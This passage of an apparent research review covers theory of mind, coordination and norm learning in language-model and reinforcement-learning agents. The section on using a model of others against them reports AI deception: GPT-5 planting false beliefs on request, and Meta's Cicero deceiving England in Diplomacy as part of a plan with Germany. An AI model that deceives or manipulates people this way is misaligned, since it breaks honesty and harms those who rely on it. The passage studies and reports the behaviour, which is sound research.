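Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a guess once the guess's score reaches 0.7. If the score starts at zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which bring it to 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and the agent starts looking for a better guess. The written guesses are an explicit model of the other player.

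Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios. In a cooking game, its advantage over other language-model agents was clearest when the partner was competent, which suggests that it made use of what the partner did. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players walk around collecting resources, it earned more than any other agent in five of ten scenarios. It did well with tit-for-tat partners because it cooperated steadily and forgave occasional defections. When a partner began by defecting but could change, the agent defected in return until the partner cooperated.

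Even so, OPRE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, earned the most overall in that game. Cross and colleagues think OPRE may have collected resources more efficiently, since their own agent often walked past nearby resources to fetch distant ones. They also point out that fixed rules such as tit-for-tat can earn a lot in this game without inferring anything about the partner. So the rewards alone do not show how much their agent's guesses about its partner contributed.

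Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated these questions in a simple hide-and-seek game. Two players repeatedly choose between two places. The seeker wins if both choose the same place, and the hider wins otherwise. Because the opponents were programs whose beliefs the researchers could read, the researchers could check a language model's account of its opponent against the truth.

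When GPT-5.4 had to estimate an opponent's beliefs from past moves, its estimates were less accurate than a constant answer of 50%. It made the best available choice 66.7% of the time, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the correct beliefs, though this comparison covered only 54 decisions from six matches. GPT-5.4 could use the beliefs but could not work them out from behaviour. SimpleToM found the reverse pattern, in which models could say what Mary knew but did not use it.

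A player can also win this game without accurately estimating what the opponent will do. If the opponent will hide on the left with probability 0.9, a seeker who thinks the probability is 0.55 will still make the right choice. After reinforcement learning, one of the smaller models in the study scored 38 out of a possible 50 as seeker against an opponent that used win-stay-lose-shift, but −9 against GPT-5.4. It had apparently learned to beat a particular pattern. Xie and colleagues conclude that better play is evidence of adaptation but does not by itself show theory of mind. Their game is purely competitive, but the same doubt applies to cooperation, which a simple habit of reciprocating may be enough to produce.

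Some failures of cooperation have little to do with understanding a partner. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and can discuss it afterwards. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Most of the models tested soon emptied the lake, and even the best sustained a shared resource in only about half of its runs.

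The agents did much better with a prompt based on *universalization*, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did that?" The prompt included the most each agent could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount. With 100 tonnes in the lake, the limit is 10 tonnes each, because the remaining 50 tonnes double back to 100. If everyone takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, and the lake holds 50 the next month.

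An agent can follow this reasoning without knowing what the others believe or want. The prompt also included the result of the arithmetic, so the number may have contributed as much to the improvement as the moral idea did. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they did not work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run.

### When two partners think alike

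A deeper model of a partner is not always better. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied a game in which two players simultaneously choose A or B. Each player gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Over the game's 15 rounds, a player can earn at most 75 points.

Suppose both players have just chosen A. A player at depth 0 reacts to the last move, without considering its partner's reasoning, and switches to B. A player at depth 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A player at depth 2 expects its partner to reason at depth 1 and stay with A, so it switches to B. Two players at the same depth therefore make the same choice and score nothing, and so do players at depths 0 and 2.

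Mu and colleagues ran this game and others with agents based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the other two games in the table, fewer steps are better.

| Depths of the two players | Points in the A-or-B game | Steps to pass each other in a grid (limit 30) | Steps to cook and deliver soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
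| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 48.9 |

Pairs succeeded only when one player reasoned exactly one step further than the other. Two players at depth 2 did far worse than a player at depth 1 paired with one that did not model anyone.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth by tracking which depth has best predicted the partner's moves. It scored at least 70 points with partners at every fixed depth. But when two of these agents played each other and both always used the depth that had predicted best so far, they kept adjusting in the same way and scored 0. A version that chose among the depths at random, favouring those that had predicted well, averaged 68 points with a copy of itself.

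The game's design partly explains these failures. The players could not talk, and their positions were identical, so nothing determined who should give way. A convention or a single message such as "I'll take A" would have solved the problem. When the researchers added a third option and made the agents' choices more random, mismatched pairs scored between 40 and 66 points, and some matched pairs did no better. Depth of reasoning matters most when there are few ways to coordinate and both players follow their reasoning rigidly.

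### Using the model against the other person

An agent can use the same predictions to help its partner or to take advantage of it. Cross and colleagues' agent was especially good at a version of rock, paper, scissors. It won little or lost until one of its guesses about its opponent passed the threshold, and then it won consistently, particularly against opponents who always played the same thing. In an eight-player version, it could also choose which opponents to challenge, and the best choices were those it knew it could beat. It did worse in some mixed groups, and in one episode a minority of the players exploited it.

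Deception goes further, because the agent also changes what the other believes. Training in theory of mind led three-year-olds to lie in a hiding game, and GPT-5 can plant false beliefs when researchers ask it to. Deception can also arise from ordinary strategic play, as Meta's 2022 program Cicero shows. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and then move simultaneously. It predicts what the other players will do, partly from their messages, and writes messages to suit its own plans. In 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

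Meta designed Cicero to be largely honest by training it to write messages that matched the moves it intended. Peter Park and colleagues nevertheless found cases of deception in its published games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, cooperated with Germany and deceived England as part of the same plan. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed it.

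Theory of mind might also protect an agent from exploitation. The Reciprocator outcompeted a strategy designed for extortion, whereas Weis and colleagues' adaptive agents gave in to extorters. The agents' different objectives probably explain this. An adaptive agent that maximizes only its own reward will accept an unfair deal if refusing would earn it even less. A Reciprocator stops valuing its partner's payoff once it infers that the partner is not another Reciprocator, so it refuses to cooperate even when giving in would have earned it more over the whole game.

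## How can an agent infer a group's norms from what its members do?

An agent that considers norms as a possible explanation for behaviour still has to tell them apart from preferences, because both can lead to the same actions. A woman who walks the long way round an orchard full of ripe apples may dislike apples, or she may be obeying a rule against taking them. The best clue to a norm is behaviour that goes against people's own interests and recurs among people who want different things.

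### Four walkers or one?

Suppose the stranger starts by giving the rule a probability of 0.05. If the rule exists, he expects each passer-by to avoid the orchard with probability 0.95. If it does not, he expects 30% of people to avoid it anyway, because they aren't hungry or don't like apples. These figures are only illustrative. After three different people have walked round the orchard, Bayes' rule gives

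0.05 × 0.95³ / (0.05 × 0.95³ + 0.95 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.63

| Different people seen avoiding the orchard | Probability that there is a rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.98 |

If a fifth person walked in and picked an apple, the probability would drop from 0.84 to 0.27.

Seeing the same woman make the detour four times is weaker evidence of a rule than seeing four different people make it. If she dislikes apples, she will avoid the orchard on every trip, so the probability of all four detours without a rule is 0.3, rather than 0.3⁴ (about 0.008). The probability of a rule then rises only to about 0.13. One person's tastes are a poor guide to another's, whereas a norm applies to everyone, so an agent learns more about norms by watching many people than by watching one person for longer.

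*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports evidence that people also infer norms by combining what they see different individuals do. In one of its two stories, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who is watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops some paper in the street and Darcy can object. The 200 American participants thought a norm against leaving trays was less likely if Bailey left the tray, but their estimate rose if Casey then objected.

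The experiment also tested whether people think a norm can change what Bailey wants, or can make Bailey return the tray without wanting to. Participants believed in both effects. A model that included both effects predicted their judgments best in the littering story, but simpler models did slightly better in the tray story. Models that left out either norms or desires did worse in both stories. Many participants were sure from the start that these norms existed, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how people learn unfamiliar norms.

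When a robot learns safety rules by watching experts, the experts' behaviour can have more than one explanation. According to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, so its method requires the reward to be known. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) also starts from known rewards, and looks for constraints that forbid high-reward actions the expert did not take.

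*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses several experts who have different goals but obey the same constraints, such as drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance from other cars. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the robot is then allowed to act only as a mixture of the experts. If every driver's average risk is within the limit, any weighted average of their risks is too, so the robot doesn't need to know where anyone was going. The drawback is that the robot also avoids things that are allowed but that no expert happened to do.

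### A game with norms in it

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) designed agents that learn norms from one another while pursuing their own interests. The agents live in a grid with apple orchards and a river. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The environment physically allows agents to empty an orchard or take apples from a neighbour's land.

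The formal model is a *norm-augmented Markov game*, which adds a set of possible norms to an ordinary Markov game and gives each agent a prior probability for each norm. A norm is a function ν that takes an agent's history (its past actions and the states in which it took them) and returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. A norm counts as in force if the agents comply with it nearly all the time.

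The norms come in two forms:

- A *prohibition* forbids an action that has a certain effect. For example, an agent must not move onto a square that holds apples and lies in somebody else's territory.
- An *obligation* has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

Believing in a norm changes what an agent wants to do. From its ordinary reward *R*, the agent subtracts the cost it expects to bear for breaking norms:

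*R*′ = *R* − Σ P(ν) · *C*(ν) · ν(*h*)

The sum covers all the possible norms. P(ν) is the agent's probability that norm ν is in force, *C*(ν) is the agent's own penalty for breaking that norm, and ν(*h*) is 1 if the agent's history *h* breaks it. In the experiments, an apple is worth 1, and the penalty is 0.01 for an action and 1 for breaking a prohibition. Taking a neighbour's apple is therefore worth 0.99 − P(ν), or 0.49 if the agent gives the prohibition a probability of 0.5.

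Obligations make planning harder because they extend over time, so the agents switch between two modes. Normally an agent plans to collect as much reward as it can without breaking prohibitions, and ignores obligations. When something triggers an obligation, the agent plans the most efficient way to fulfill it, still respecting the prohibitions, and then goes back to collecting apples. It handles multiple pending obligations in the order they arose. This saves computation, but an agent cannot prepare for an obligation before it is triggered, for instance by staying near the river.

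### Weighing 68 possible rules

An agent learns the norms by inverse planning with β = 1. Each hypothesis it considers is that the other agents know a particular rule is in force and plan accordingly. If an agent leaves a neighbour's apples alone, that is evidence of a prohibition, because without one it would probably have taken them. Every agent in these experiments gets the same reward for an apple, so a newcomer never has to work out whether another agent dislikes apples.

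Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan supplied a list of 68 possible rules, each with a prior probability of 0.05. Any combination of them might be in force, so there are 2⁶⁸ possibilities, or about 300 billion billion. The agents cannot consider them all, so they use a *mean-field approximation*, which keeps one probability for each rule and updates it as if that rule were the only one. This requires only 68 updates, but an agent can no longer take into account that one rule may already explain the evidence for another.

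An agent must also decide how to act on a rule it is unsure about. Working out the expected consequences for every combination of rules would take too long, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tried two shortcuts. A *threshold* agent obeys a rule only once its probability reaches 0.95. A *sampling* agent picks a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps, then picks again. If a rule has a probability of 0.3, a threshold agent never obeys it, while a sampling agent obeys it about 30% of the time. Sampling makes behaviour less steady, but it lets agents try out rules that nobody is sure of.

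### Newcomers, generations and new rules

In the first experiment, a newcomer spent 300 steps with three experienced agents that practised up to five norms. It learned most of these norms in that time, whereas learners that rely only on trial, error and punishment typically need millions of steps. It remained unsure whether a farmer had a duty to pay a cleaner, and gave this duty an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude wrongly that there was no such duty.

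The newcomer also came to believe in many rules that the others were not practising.

| Norms practised by the experienced agents | Share of these norms that the newcomer learned | Share of the newcomer's rules that were among these norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

With five norms in force, the newcomer typically learned around four of them, plus roughly nine other rules. Some of the extra rules were harmless because they followed from real norms. For example, anyone who must clean a river that is 30% polluted must also clean one that is 40% polluted. Others were wrong. The newcomer inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty and so nobody ever broke this rule. Three-year-olds also see norms where there are none, but usually after seeing a single action, whereas this newcomer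 had watched three agents for 300 steps.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan next compared groups that practised all five norms with groups that practised none. The agents' total reward kept growing and most orchards survived in the groups with norms, but the orchards soon dried up in the groups without them. Cleaning the river helped most, and the rule against picking apples where few remained made little difference. Three of the four agents in each group knew the norms from the start, so this result is better evidence that the norms help than that the method of learning them works.

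To test whether norms could outlive the agents that followed them, the researchers created a group of six agents, two in each role. At first, three of the six knew the norms. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer who didn't know the norms took over its role. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the groups lost their obligations even when agents lived for 600.

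One reason is that a young cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. Another is that these agents sampled new rules every ten steps, so a cleaner could set off for the river, fail to draw the cleaning rule the next time, and go back to eating apples. The young cleaner then saw a cleaner ignoring a dirty river, which lowered its belief in the duty and made it less likely to clean.

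In the last experiment, three agents started with no established norms. They sampled rules to try, watched one another, and came to agree on some of the rules without any punishment. The average probability they assigned to these rules rose gradually, then agreement came quickly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan detected agreement with the geometric mean, which stays low if even one agent is unconvinced. For example, beliefs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.64 but a geometric mean of 0.21. However, the published curves cover only rules that the agents ended up believing, so they don't show how often a rule that an agent tried was adopted.

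Some of the rules were useful, such as one that required egalitarians to clean the river. Others were pointless, such as "don't move if you are facing east". Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this is probably because the agents minded breaking any rule they believed in, whether or not it did any good.

### What the agents do not ask about each other

These agents treat others as planners with desires. They assume that everyone else already knows the norms for certain, rather than inferring what each of them believes about the norms. This is a strong form of *shared normativity*, the assumption that most others comply with one common set of norms, which the agent still has to learn.

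Assuming shared normativity greatly reduces the number of estimates an agent must keep. In a group of six with 68 possible rules, each agent keeps 68 probabilities. If it also estimated how strongly each of the other five believed in each rule, it would need another 340 numbers. Estimating what those five believed about one another's beliefs and about its own would take another 1,700. The assumption also lets an agent treat everyone's behaviour as evidence about the same set of rules, which is why the stranger learned so much more from four walkers than from one.

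*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) makes a similar assumption, inferring shared norms from actions that do not seem to benefit those who take them. Its method also updates belief in a norm according to how well the norm appears to work. This could help a group settle on useful norms, but it would be a poor way to detect a pointless norm that people follow.

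Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the assumption may be false because others may be uncertain too. In their last experiment, no agent knew the norms. If one agent tried standing still while facing east, the others interpreted this as the behaviour of an agent that knew the rules. They became more likely to stand still themselves, which the first agent then took as confirmation. Three agents could therefore become certain of a rule for which none of them had independent evidence. This does little harm when agents mainly need to agree, as with which side of the road to drive on, but it is a bad way to learn whether a burdensome rule is worth keeping.

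Divided groups cause a different error. Suppose half of a village thinks the orchard is off limits and the other half doesn't. The stranger sees two people avoid it and two walk in. With the same illustrative figures as before, his estimate of the probability that a rule exists falls to about 0.003, and he may pick an apple in front of someone who strongly objects. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can learn separate obligations for cleaners and farmers, but only because the two look different and the list of possible rules includes some that mention their appearance. The agents couldn't learn separate rules for groups with no visible difference. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting such sub-communities as one of the research questions for norm-learning agents.

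The agents would also misunderstand a group in which everyone dislikes a rule but thinks the others approve of it. Because everyone complies, an agent would correctly predict what people do, but it would not know that they are mistaken about each other or that an honest conversation might end the norm. It would also start to comply, making the rule look even more popular. In Bicchieri's terms, these agents learn what people do but never form normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do.

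In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) taught 1,348 participants one of three procedures for sharing a virtual car park. In each round, two partners chose spaces at the same time. They paid a high price if they chose the same space and got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. In one procedure, partners took turns getting the cheaper space.

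Partners who had learned different procedures and could not talk tended to lose or simplify them, for instance by no longer taking turns, so that one person always got the better deal. They were much better at preserving the more complicated procedures when they could exchange messages halfway through. The messages presumably helped because neither partner could see which procedure the other had in mind.

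### Being told the rule

Instruction can teach a rule that nobody has broken, or a duty that has not yet come up. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) presented a program that learns from plain English sentences. It stores separately how acceptable and how common each kind of behaviour is in each kind of place. "You should not steal" changes how acceptable the program rates stealing, and "People sometimes steal" changes how common it rates it, so the program can learn that stealing is both wrong and fairly common. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents cannot make this distinction because they treat a rule that people often break as not in force.

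People who give instructions may disagree. Suppose a bus driver tells the program, "You may eat on the bus", and a friend tells it, "You should not eat on the bus". The program gives 0.9 of each statement's weight to what the speaker claimed and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, in case the speaker is unreliable. It then combines the statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that keeps ignorance separate from disagreement:

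| | Friend: forbidden (0.9) | Friend: uncommitted (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: optional (0.9) | 0.81, contradictory | 0.09 for optional |
| Driver: uncommitted (0.1) | 0.09 for forbidden | 0.01 uncommitted |

The program discards the contradictory 0.81 and divides the remaining values by their total, 0.19. This gives 0.47 for optional, 0.47 for forbidden and 0.05 uncommitted. Suppose a second friend then says not to eat, a stranger says one should, and a sign says one can. The split between optional and forbidden stays about the same, but the uncommitted share falls below 0.01, so the remaining uncertainty comes from divided opinion rather than too little evidence. But the program gives the stranger as much weight as the driver, who is more likely to know the bus company's rules.

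Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that stated a norm and 135 that did not. It recognised all 100 and misclassified only four of the others as norms. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The sentences were short and followed a few set patterns, so the test shows that the program reads simple instructions reliably, but not that it could apply them.

Instructions can also convey information that the speaker doesn't state. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) describes a robot that learns from permissions ("Don't throw this wallet away"), general rules ("Don't touch dirty things") and claims of ownership ("This is my desk"). It stores a probability that each person owns each object, and can generalise from instructions about particular objects to a rule. The rules it infers also affect its estimates of who owns what.

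Most of these systems depend on a hand-written list of possible rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that large language models could help by supplying prior probabilities for norms or by translating written rules into a form an agent can plan with.

### Language models as newcomers

Language models already know many human norms from their training, so researchers have to invent new ones to test whether a model can learn norms from a group. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) includes 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated place, such as a café, with six to ten agents in all. The newcomer isn't told the norm, but a red cross appears for one step on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks without ever breaking the norm.

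Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 55.3% of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than obeying it. The figure for people was 88%, but it is based on only the best performance on each of 25 norms. This means people can solve the tests, but the figure doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

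The models learned most from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw others come closer 173 times without punishment, but changed its mind only when it was punished itself in a way the belief could not explain. A Bayesian learner would have needed far less evidence. With the figures from the orchard, two open violations would lower a belief from 0.95 to 0.09, even if the learner ignored the lack of punishment. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and learning from their own mistakes.

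Li and colleagues also trained a small model to choose permitted actions and judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. On norms it had not trained on, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from what others did.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, set a subtler test, in which a newcomer discusses exam questions with two other language models. The others follow a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol in every message. If the newcomer breaks it, they reply only "No response." instead of sharing their reasoning. A newcomer that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, so the researchers added a second model to edit its messages. Some versions of this editor wrote down a guess at the norm, but the most reliable was the simplest, which just made the newcomer's message resemble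 the others'.

Copying worked less well once the other agents also had personal habits. If the norm was to include a symbol and one agent also had a habit of writing "velmish", the newcomer often did both. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers kept copying, ran short of space, and did worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. With the best editing model, both scores fell by more than half. Children also copy unnecessary actions, partly because they see them as norms, but they copy less when it leaves them worse off.

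Shared normativity would help here, because a norm should appear in everyone's behaviour and a habit in only one agent's. With the orchard figures, if one agent shows a behaviour and the other doesn't, the probability that it is a norm falls from 0.05 to about 0.01.

One of Wynn and colleagues' editors estimated what each member of the group believed the norm to be, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents avoid doing. It did especially well with norms about symbols, but it was not the best editor overall and still copied irrelevant habits. This is only weak evidence against modelling such beliefs, because both members of the group knew the norm and agreed about it. Estimating each member's beliefs separately would be more useful in a group whose members disagreed.

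## Can agents learn norms without modelling minds at all?

Agents can learn to follow and enforce norms without representing what anyone believes or wants. In some simulations, they learn to do this from one another's punishments. Populations of language models have also settled on shared conventions when each agent remembered only its own recent encounters. But these learners had other help, such as a visible mark on any agent that had broken a rule. Those that started from scratch also needed far more experience than agents that reason about others' plans.

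### Predicting what the group will punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built an agent that learns norms much as a driver new to a city learns its customs from car horns. The driver notices what others honk at, avoids doing it, and in time honks at it herself.

In their simulations, an agent can "zap" another agent nearby with a beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, it either zaps, which counts as disapproval, or doesn't, which counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these decisions across the group, including what the agent making the decision could see. Each agent uses the record to train its own *classifier*, a network that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier estimates the probability Ψ that a member of the group would zap in a given scene. The agent then receives an internal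 reward for siding with the group:

- +α if it zaps and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not zap.

In one game α was 1, β was 2 and an apple was worth 1, so an agent lost the value of two apples if it zapped someone the group would have spared. The agent learns by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning to find food and to avoid whatever gets it zapped, with no representation of another agent's beliefs, desires or plans.

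Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which agents have to agree on a plan and then share the work. In the first, 16 agents live in a field with 384 sites for red, green or blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green instead of red. Planting also takes time that an agent could use for eating. In the second game, agents clean up two kinds of pollution, and apples grow best if everyone concentrates on the same kind.

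Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and tend to turn grey if they only eat, so others can recognise free riders by sight. A first zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target's score and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

The control agents used the same learning algorithm and could also zap, but had no reward for siding with the group. They struggled to cooperate. Groups with the classifier and its reward earned more in both games, even after penalties for being zapped, and one colour came to cover more than half of the berry field on average. These agents zapped about as often as the controls in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how they used their zaps.

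Which norm a group learned depended partly on luck. If a group happened to plant a lot of blue early on and zapped agents that didn't, the classifiers learned this pattern and the group could get stuck with blue, even though it was no agent's favourite.

In the cleaning game, the researchers also tested which parts of the design mattered.

| Change to the agent | Effect on the group's total reward |
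|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises sharply at first, then falls |
| The agent learns only from zaps it observed itself | Smaller gain, but still better than the controls |
| α and β are both 0.9 | Slightly smaller gain, but still better than the controls |

The first result illustrates a general difficulty with learning from sanctions. Once everyone obeys a norm, there are no violations to punish, so the classifier receives no more examples and may forget the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this by freezing the classifier after 50 million steps, although they could not confirm that forgetting caused the problem.

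The agents also did not have to work out what counts as a sanction. Drivers honk to warn people as well as to scold them, and listeners can usually tell which because they can guess what the driver is thinking. The simulation treats every zap as disapproval, although agents also zap rivals to get at food. The researchers suspect that the first "norm" a classifier learns may be something like "zap anyone who might take the berry you can see". An agent that considered why others zap might be able to tell a punishment from an attack.

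### Practice with a pointless rule

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reported that a group can learn a useful rule better if it also has a pointless one. Eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it reduces the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one did the harm.

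The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, any agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. In the third, eating one particular harmless berry had the same effect. Agents could punish each other in all three conditions, but they gained from it only if the target had changed colour.

| Target of the punishment | Punisher | Target | Group total |
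|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

A punishment usually comes sooner than the poison and takes away 35 points at once, nearly the full value of nine berries, so it is much easier to learn from.

The 2022 article reports that the rule against the poisonous berry improved overall returns and that the pointless rule improved them further. Statistics in an earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), suggest a more limited benefit. In that version, groups without rules never learned to avoid the poison, and groups with both rules avoided it better than groups with one. Late in training, the groups with both rules also ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. But their total reward was higher only in the middle of training. The difference was statistically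 reliable in the third and fourth of ten training periods, after correction for the number of comparisons.

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to a difference between enforcing rules and obeying them. An agent that has learned to chase and hit a marked neighbour can use this skill to enforce any rule, but it has to learn separately which berries to avoid. A second rule produces more marked agents, which gives the others more practice at punishing. Reliable punishment then makes both rules easier to learn. In the earlier version, successful punishments rose before the number of forbidden berries eaten began to fall, which supports this account. Some groups with one rule also relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no groups with two rules did.

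These agents learned to enforce and obey rules without representing minds, but the rules were built into the environment, which also marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had a harder task because the group itself determined what it would punish.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can reach agreement without punishing one another. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, 2025) tested groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents separately picked a name from a shared list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, then saw each other's choice. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

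The groups still settled on one name. They chose some names more often than others, even where individual agents had no initial preference. A minority that always used a different name could then convert everyone else, though it had to be much larger for some models than for others.

An agent can behave this way without modelling its partners. Suppose each ordinary agent meets five partners and then adopts the name that most of them used. Everyone uses an old name until a minority arrives that always uses a new one. The table shows what share of the ordinary agents in a large population would then use the new name.

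| Committed minority | After 5 meetings | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 | After 25 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 10% | 20% | 32% | 48% | 70% | 92% |

With a 10% minority, an ordinary agent rarely meets three minority members in five rounds, and the new name never catches on. With 25%, the agents that switch early make the new name common enough that others switch too. The language models may have used a more sophisticated strategy, but this one would have been enough. They also arrived at only a convention, since the game took points away for a mismatch but no agent disapproved of another or punished it.

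In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) designed agents that urge each other to follow norms. The agents run on language models, live in a simulated town called Smallville, and start with conflicting preferences. A few "norm entrepreneurs" begin with personal norms, such as "no smoking indoors", and give each norm an importance score from 1 to 100. When an entrepreneur sees another agent break one of its norms, it starts a conversation.

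The listener picks out any norm that came up and checks that the norm fits what the speaker said, is new, has the right type (what people usually do or what they ought to do) and does not conflict with the listener's own norms. If the norm passes, the listener adds it to its database and takes it into account when planning. Agents can also learn norms by watching others, and from time to time they merge specific norms into more general ones.

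In every run, all the agents came to accept and act on some shared standards, and conflicts almost disappeared. One habitual smoker gradually accepted the ban on smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of it. Norms about what people ought to do were easier to establish than norms about what they usually do.

None of these components records what another agent believes. Each agent stores its own norms and compares others' behaviour with them. But the underlying language model may track beliefs implicitly, as researchers have found in some open-weight models. These agents are therefore weak evidence that norms can spread without mindreading. The language model had also presumably learned about smoking bans from its training data. A better test would use invented norms and an open-weight model, and check whether the norms still spread after researchers disrupt the model's internal activity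 that encodes beliefs.

### How much experience does each kind of learner need?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan claim that their agents, which learn norms by Bayesian inference from what others do, need orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learners that rely on sanctions. The raw figures support this claim, although the two kinds of agent started with very different advantages. The Bayesian newcomer learned most of a group's norms in 300 steps, while most of the learning in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game took about 100 million, more than 300,000 times as many.

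| | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer | Vinitsky and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The whole environment and everyone's actions | An image of the nearby squares and a record of all sanctions |
| What it can do at the start | Plan, using a reasonably accurate model of the environment and the other agents | Nothing useful, since it has to learn to see, move and eat |
| Which norms it considers | A list of 68 rules, in a language with terms for things such as territory and roles | Any pattern that its classifier can detect in a single image |
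| Whom it learns from | Three experienced agents that already follow the norms | Fifteen other beginners, with no norms yet |

Much of the 100 million steps therefore went on skills that the newcomer had from the start, and on creating norms rather than learning existing ones. The newcomer also gained a lot from its list of rules, which an agent could use without thinking about minds. Suppose an agent gives a rule on the list a prior probability of 0.05, and expects others to punish half of all breaches but only 1% of permitted actions. If it sees someone punished for an action that would break the rule, the posterior is

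0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

A second punishment raises it to 0.99. This agent learns quickly without considering what anyone wants, but it might confuse the rule with others on the list that forbid the same action.

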